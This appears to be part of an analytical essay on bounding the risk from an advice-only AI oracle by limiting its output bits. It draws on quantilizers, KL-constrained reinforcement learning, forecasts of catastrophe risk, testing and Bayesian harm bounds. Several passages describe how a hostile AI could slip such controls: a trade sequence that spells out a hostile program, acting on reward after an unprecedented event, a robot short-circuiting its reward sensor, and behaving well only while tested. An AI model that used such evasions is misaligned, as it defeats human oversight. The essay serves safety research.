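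Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing. The quantilizers beat systems trained purely to maximize the stated reward in all three. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, a quantilizer that used the best 1% of recordings clearly beat plain imitation, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey had only samples from the base distribution, as operators usually would. If 380 recordings contained no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8% at 95% confidence. A sample of that size is far too small to confirm a baseline of one in a million.

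Human behaviour may also become a riskier baseline as people's tools change. MIRI hoped that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to a more dangerous AI because such an act would be bizarre under the base distribution, but it would not be bizarre if people routinely handed tasks to powerful AI systems. If the designers apply the fraction to each action separately, the factors by which the AI can raise each action's probability multiply over a series. In Taylor's example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and a computer elsewhere records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs them as a program. Each trade is at most twice as likely as it would be under a coin toss, but a million trades could spell out the code of a hostile AI.

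### A predictor of the adviser

Asking a person for 1,000 answers to every question is expensive, so developers usually train a model to predict what the person would do and use the model as the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can remove the protection. Suppose a trusted adviser would never send a certain message, but the predictor was trained on too few examples to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An AI that is allowed to double the predictor's probabilities can send the message one time in 500. Its divergence from the adviser is then infinite, even though it has barely diverged from the predictor.

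Their main theorem shows that a very careful predictor has this problem whenever something happens for the first time. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about how the adviser behaves, and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. For any hypothesis, there is another in which the adviser behaves the same way until some unprecedented event, then pursues the AI's reward as effectively as possible. The adviser's past behaviour fits both equally well. If the second program is 30 bits longer, it keeps at least 2^-30 times the weight of the first, or about one in a billion. The AI can therefore wait for the event and then pursue its reward with certainty, which uses about 30 bits of the limit, even if the adviser would never have behaved that way.

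More training data hardly helps, because the theorem depends on the amount of data only in that simple events are less likely to be unprecedented after a long record. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record lengthens, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

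For an oracle with a very short output, the theorem alone is less worrying. A program that recognizes an event and then seeks reward might well be hundreds of bits longer than the original, and twenty bits of output would leave a starting probability of 2^-300 negligible. But the theorem gives only a minimum for the probability that a predictor assigns to such behaviour, and real predictors can assign a much higher probability to something simple.

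Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained a copy to play a teacher in conversation with the original model, which played the student. The teacher earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher could diverge from the original model by at most 10 nats (14 bits) over the whole conversation in some runs and 20 nats (29 bits) in others.

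With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Silence used up nats mainly at the start. Once the conversation contained several empty turns, the original model itself predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently. The language model GPT-3.5 rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

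A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a one-in-22,000 event into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained model stayed within 10 nats of the predictor while departing further from the people it was meant to imitate. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and its training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment also didn't test whether plans that earn nearly the maximum reward are generally simple. But it does show a model finding behaviour that is further from human conduct than the predictor's probabilities implied.

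They propose a more cautious predictor that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the adviser and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the adviser would. An AI limited to 2^k times the predictor's probabilities is therefore also limited to 2^k times the adviser's. The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

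### A random acceptable answer

Fischer's random test doesn't require predicting a person, because its baseline is a random choice among the answers that meet a standard. The factor of 2^k still applies, but p depends on how high the operators set the standard.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents that sometimes receive the wrong reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. An agent that always seeks the highest reported reward will stay in the shower. They conclude that choosing at random among states with high reported rewards can help if good states greatly outnumber the corrupted ones.

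Suppose 1,000 states have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the five worst all have a reported reward of 1. This fits one of the paper's simplifying assumptions, that at most a fraction x of the risky states have a true reward below x.

| Lowest acceptable reward | Good states that pass | Corrupted states that pass | Baseline p | Break-even bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 6.7 |
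| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 5 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 5 | 83% | 0.3 |

A higher standard removes good states and leaves all the corrupted ones. The operators can see how many states pass, but they can't tell which are corrupted, or they would exclude them. Everitt and colleagues also prove that some assumption about the errors is necessary. If any reward could be wrong in any way, no agent could guarantee a worst-case shortfall less than half that of the worst possible agent.

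*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes account of this when it bounds the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors with similar errors, takes the largest dangerous share in any group as the baseline, and multiplies it by a constant that limits the effect of training. The dangerous share among all randomly initialized predictors would be a poor baseline because nearly all of them predict badly. If the largest share in any group were one in a billion and the constant were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The constant plays the same role as 2^k, so 1,000 corresponds to about ten bits.

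An entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested a way to make the oracle respect such a limit. The oracle would write a program that produces random answers, together with a proof that no answer is more than c times as likely as it would be in a random draw from the acceptable ones. If c is 1, the oracle can influence only whether it answers. Each doubling of c makes its task easier and gives it one more bit of influence. The entrant warned against repeatedly raising c until the oracle answers, which carries the same danger as relaxing Fischer's test after each refusal.

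The same entrant noticed that a random acceptable answer may be more dangerous than one people would produce. If the task is to write a program that predicts a sequence well, careful programmers might write a safe one even though a random program that passes the test would be unsafe. The trusted adviser would then have a lower p than the random draw for the same question and pass mark.

### What the message decides

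An alarm sends only one bit, so its designers can't shorten the message. They can still lower p by changing what the officer does with it. Suppose the officer considers launching only if a separate radar station also reports missiles, which it does by mistake one time in 1,000. The table assumes one message on an ordinary day with no attack.

| What the message affects | Launch after "attack" | Launch after random messages | Ceiling for one bit |
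|---|---|---|---|
| The officer may launch on the message alone | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| The officer may launch only if radar agrees | 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.05% |
| The message decides which radar engineers inspect first | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

Requiring the radar to agree reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as removing ten bits from a longer message. This works only if the radar's mistakes are independent of the AI and the AI can't interfere with the radar. The benefit also shrinks with repeated use. An AI that could foresee the radar's mistakes might send "no attack" until the radar was about to make one, and over 1,000 days it would have a 39% chance of causing a launch.

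The same approach could give Armstrong's funder a longer list of projects. With a baseline of one in a million and a tolerated risk of one in 10,000, the list is limited to 100. Suppose reviewers examine the project the oracle chooses and would stop 99% of dangerous projects. A random project then has a one in 100 million chance of being dangerous and passing review, so the oracle may choose among 10,000. The guarantee holds even if the oracle knows which dangerous projects the reviewers would miss, because p already includes those projects.

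## What forecasts, trials and tests say about the baseline

Whichever baseline we choose, nobody has measured the probability of catastrophe for an advice-only AI. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts of large disasters and from trials of what people achieve with an AI's advice. Any probability p converts into log2(1/p) break-even bits, so we can compare results from very different studies on one scale.

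### Forecasts in bits

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance, or 8.4 break-even bits, that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median rose to 1.5%, or 6.1 bits, when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. By this estimate, that capability lowers the break-even point by 2.3 bits.

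Safeguards can reverse some of the increase in risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4%, a difference of 1.6 bits, if AI companies also prevented users from tricking their models into ignoring restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast for 2028 should then have been 1.5%. But a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, again found a median of 0.3%. They asked different people about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion, so the two medians aren't strictly comparable.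 Still, people may raise their estimates more for a hypothetical result than for one that has already happened.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds a similar increase using a different method, a simple model based on historical cases as well as expert opinion. In the model, if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks, the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or by 2.7 bits.

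The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers AI catastrophes more generally. In May and June 2026, it asked experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They answered once for a future in which AI remains a capable assistant and once for a future in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

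| Event | Condition | Median expert forecast | Break-even bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 in 2028 | None | 0.3% | 8.4 |
| The same epidemic | AI matches top virologists on a test | 1.5% | 6.1 |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2030 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 10.3 |
| The same catastrophe by 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% | 6.6 |
| The same catastrophe by 2100 | Slow AI progress | 2% | 5.6 |
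| The same catastrophe by 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% | 3.3 |
| AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050 | None | 62% | 0.7 |

The break-even budget depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In the last row, where 50 deaths are enough, the budget is less than one bit, so a single yes-or-no answer exceeds it.

None of these figures is the p in the formula for an oracle. The biological forecasts are about people who do harm with help from AI, and the newer ones include AI systems that act in the world directly. Neither survey covered an AI that can send only a few bits. That limit would lower p by blocking many of the routes that forecasters probably had in mind. But people who set up a channel and prepare to act on its answers can also raise the risk, as the officer with the missile alarm did.

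An older set of forecasts covers catastrophes from all causes combined, including nuclear weapons, disease and AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarizes a 2022 tournament whose participants earned money for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, or 2.3 and 4.1 bits. Among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, the medians were 9% and 1%, or 3.5 and 6.6 bits. Months of debate changed few minds. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 shorter-term questions, which gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for the century.

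In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six, or 2.6 bits. For natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, he put it at about one in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. By his estimates, then, things people have built or might build account for the loss of nearly 11 bits of headroom. This fits the view that the baseline is moderate better than the view that it is tiny, although most of the risk in Ord's total doesn't involve anyone taking advice from an oracle.

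Ord thought each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, an error of 1.6 bits either way. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that even wider uncertainty, spanning orders of magnitude, may be appropriate. The biological forecasts support this. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, or 7.6 bits, so forecasters in the two groups would set very different limits for the same oracle.

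The wording of a question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* describes an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was 750,000 times lower. That is a difference of 19.5 bits, almost as much as twenty yes-or-no answers can carry. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the question.

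In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace how an AI failure might spread, defeat people's attempts to stop it and leave no way to recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, and they don't estimate the probability of extinction. That may be a sensible way to study the risk, but operators can't calculate a bit budget without an estimate of p, or at least a maximum for it.

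### From the world to one answer

A forecast for the whole world covers a vast number of conversations, so the risk from any one answer could be much smaller than the forecast. Suppose that AI systems give a trillion answers, and that the chance of any of them causing a catastrophe is 1%. If that risk is spread evenly, it is 10^-14 per answer, which gives a break-even budget of 46.5 bits. If a single one of those answers came from a hostile system, it could carry 33 bits and still add at most one in 10,000 to the risk.

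The calculation is less reassuring when more of the answers are hostile. The table assumes that each hostile answer is meant only to cause its own effect and doesn't make later answers more dangerous, so the risks can be added.

| Hostile answers out of a trillion | Their combined baseline | Largest budget per answer for a risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-14 | 33.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 10^-11 | 23.3 bits |
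| 1 million | 10^-8 | 13.3 bits |
| All | 1% | none |

If every answer is hostile, dividing the risk among a trillion answers doesn't lower the bound on the total, because each answer can multiply its share by up to 2^k. The combined risk is still at most 2^k × 1%, the same as if the whole period had been a single answer.

If the answers come from one system with one aim, their budgets add up too, and the combined baseline for n yes-or-no answers is n × 10^-14. The ceiling is therefore 2^n × n × 10^-14, which passes 100% at the 42nd answer. This case may include a trillion answers from copies of one model, since the copies could share a goal and predict one another's behaviour without exchanging messages.

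Spreading the risk evenly is also unrealistic. Most questions are about subjects such as recipes and homework, but a few come from people in charge of dangerous equipment. If 1,000 of the trillion answers carry the entire 1% risk, each of them has a baseline of one in 100,000 and a break-even budget of 16.6 bits. An oracle can usually distinguish these questions from the rest by their content, so operators need the baseline for the most dangerous questions they allow.

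### What advice achieved in trials

Trials can measure how much advice changes an outcome. Parry and colleagues describe one that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran with 153 novices. The participants spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with the materials but few instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

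The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus often used in research. In the group with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had the language models. That is a fall of about a third of a bit, but it is the difference between about five people and four, so it could easily be due to chance.

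The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), also pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In bits, that is a gain of 0.5, with an interval from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 1.4.

If ordinary use of the internet is the reference, the baseline for completing all three tasks is 6.6% and the break-even budget is 3.9 bits. The per-message limit would therefore allow four bits of advice to make success certain. But eight weeks of conversation with no limit on length produced no detectable improvement. The models fell far short of the ceiling, perhaps because laboratory work depends on manual skill that written advice can't easily supply. An officer who only has to press a button needs no such skill,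 so an oracle might get much closer to the ceiling in that case.

Forecasters had expected the models to help more. Before the results came out, their median forecasts of the success rate were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with language models, a gain of 1.2 bits. After seeing the results, those who answered again lowered their median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for their forecast if a later trial found success rates of 5% and 25%, a gain of 2.3 bits. In that case, their median forecast of an outbreak was 0.7%, only 1.2 bits above the original 0.3%, since an outbreak requires more than laboratory skill.

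Language models had a larger effect in a trial of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. If that were a ratio of probabilities, it would be about 1.6 bits. Because the comparison is with a human adviser, it is closer to the trusted-adviser baseline than to random messages. The trial also shows that an effect can exceed one bit without anybody learning a manual skill.

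These systems could send texts far longer than any budget that the per-message limit can make safe, yet they changed the outcomes by no more than a bit or two. However, none of them was trying to cause a catastrophe, and the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. Both trials also measured fairly common outcomes, whose probabilities have less room to rise. An outcome with a probability of 6.6% can become at most 15 times as likely, while one with a probability of one in a million could become a thousand times as likely, reaching one in 1,000. A trial with 77 people in each group would probably miss that increase, because an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 has only a 7% chance of occurring even once among 77 people.

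### How many clean tests a budget needs

Operators could try to measure p, the probability that a random message leads to disaster, directly by giving random messages to readers in a realistic simulation and counting the disasters. The chance of n independent tests without a disaster is (1 - p)^n, or about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean tests, operators can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

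To allow k bits with a tolerated risk of r, they need p to be at most r/2^k. The number of clean tests is then

n ≈ 3 × 2^k / r

| Budget | Highest acceptable p if r is 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 bits | 1 in 320,000 | 960,000 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 10 million | 31 million |
| 20 bits | 1 in 10 billion | 31 billion |

Every additional bit doubles the number of tests needed. At one test a minute, day and night, the 31 million tests for a ten-bit budget would take 58 years. A single disaster among them would raise the upper limit on p from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The operators would then need about 60% more tests to justify the same budget.

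Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply similar reasoning to history. They treat each year of humanity's existence, at least 200,000 in all, as a test of whether natural causes would wipe it out. They conclude that the annual probability of such an extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. At one in 87,000, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long, and at one in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. Using the longer record of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000, or 19.7 break-even bits.

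Survivorship bias could distort the historical record, since nobody would be alive to record an extinction, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it is unlikely to affect their limits. The bigger problem with applying the record to an oracle is that it contains no years in which people took an oracle's advice. The record is short even for nuclear war. The 81 years since 1945 put the annual probability below about 3.7% if it stayed constant, which leaves only 4.8 break-even bits.

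In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes another weakness of tests of an AI's behaviour. He calls them spot checks, because they are attempts to judge a system's general risk from particular cases. A dangerous AI could recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

Tests of a random-message baseline avoid this problem. The operators draw the messages themselves, so the AI can't influence the result. But people who know they are in a simulation may be more or less careful than usual. The simulation may also leave out whatever would have turned a bad decision into a catastrophe. If every test has the same omission, the tests aren't independent, and 31 million of them may provide little more evidence than a few.

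### Averaging over an uncertain baseline

Suppose operators think there is a 90% chance that p is one in a billion and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. Their average p is almost exactly one in 1,000, and the more likely hypothesis contributes less than a millionth of that average.

| Budget | Ceiling if p is 1 in a billion | Ceiling if p is 1 in 100 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 in a billion | 2% | 0.2% |
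| 3 bits | 8 in a billion | 8% | 0.8% |
| 5 bits | 32 in a billion | 32% | 3.2% |
| 7 bits | 128 in a billion | 100% | 10% |
| 20 bits | 0.1% | 100% | 10.1% |

The pessimistic hypothesis determines how many bits the operators can allow. With a tolerated risk of one in 10,000, no limit in bits is low enough here, even though the operators think it very likely that they could safely allow 16 bits. To justify allowing five bits, they would have to reduce the weight on the pessimistic hypothesis from 10% to about 0.03%. Between seven and twenty bits, however, raising the limit hardly changes the average risk, because the limit has already failed if p is one in 100 and still works well if p is one in a billion.

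*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, objects to relying on averages. It starts from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI catastrophe requires six steps, each with its own probability. In a survey for the essay, 42 people gave a catastrophe from out-of-control AI an average probability of 23%, assuming that somebody builds AI with general human abilities. Multiplying their average probabilities for the six steps gave 19%. The essay then analyzes the uncertainty in each step and reaches a best estimate of 1.6%. It concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The survey averages leave room for a little over two bits of output, and the best estimate leaves room for about six.

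A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%. The average probability of catastrophe is 50% × 50% × 50%, or 12.5%. But in half of the cases, at least two steps have a probability of 10%, so the risk is below 1%. The average comes mostly from the one case in eight in which all three steps are likely, where the risk is 73%.

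The essay is right that an average of 12.5% describes none of these cases. It warns that "means are misleading" and calls for more research into whether people live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. But operators who have to choose a budget before they know the answer face the average risk. It would be dangerous for them to use the geometric mean instead, which averages exponents rather than probabilities. For the operators with the two hypotheses, it gives a p of about five in a billion and appears to allow 14 bits at a tolerated risk of one in 10,000. The ceiling on risk at 14 bits, averaged over the two hypotheses, is 10%, which is a thousand times the risk they meant to tolerate.

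Tests could help them decide which hypothesis is true. If p were one in 100, the chance of 600 clean tests in a row would be only 0.24%. By Bayes' rule, that result would lower the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis enough to justify five bits. Under the 3/n rule, the same budget would require 960,000 clean tests. The Bayesian calculation needs far fewer because it assumes that p can have only two values. If p might also be one in 10,000, then 600 clean tests would provide almost no evidence against that possibility, and five bits could raise the risk to 0.3%.

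### Bounds for each answer

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the risk of each action before an AI carries it out. The oracle, a program that estimates probabilities, would block any action whose risk might be too high. An answer from an advice-only AI could go through the same check.

They illustrate the method with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If all the theories fit the evidence equally well, the committee can take the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, and the true probability can't be higher. A vote wouldn't give this guarantee, because the member with the correct theory might be in the minority.

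When some theories fit the evidence better than others, the method multiplies each theory's posterior probability (its probability given the evidence) by the probability of harm that the theory predicts for the proposed action. The theory with the largest product is the cautious theory, and its predicted probability of harm becomes the bound.

For the operators with two hypotheses about p, multiplying each theory's weight by its value of p gives 0.9 × 10^-9 for the optimistic theory and 0.1 × 0.01 for the pessimistic one. The pessimistic product is about a million times larger, so the bound is 1%. If tests keep coming back clean, the pessimistic theory loses weight, and after about 1,400 clean tests its product becomes the smaller one. The bound then drops to one in a billion.

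Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true probability of harm will not exceed the bound. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. They also consider the harder case of observations that depend on one another. There, the bound holds only with some probability, and tightening it generally lowers that probability.

The true theory must also have some weight from the start. Suppose the real probability is one in 100,000, which matches neither of the two theories. A run of 1,400 clean tests would be 98.6% likely, and after them the bound would fall to one in a billion, 10,000 times too low. Anyone who took that bound as a baseline and allowed ten bits would calculate a ceiling of about one in a million, when the real ceiling was 1%. Including more theories makes this mistake less likely, but it also adds pessimistic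 theories that the evidence hasn't yet ruled out, so the program may block many harmless answers.

A reliable bound on the risk from the message actually sent has a large advantage over a bit budget, because it doesn't need the factor of 2^k and so the message could be long. But the program would have to predict what people will do after reading that particular message, which a bit budget doesn't require.

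Bengio lists several problems that researchers would have to solve first. The full calculation takes too much computing power for realistic theories, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the network will make mistakes. The AI that proposes the actions might learn to find them. If one random answer in a million is dangerous but the network approves it, a hostile oracle that can choose among a million answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one such answer.
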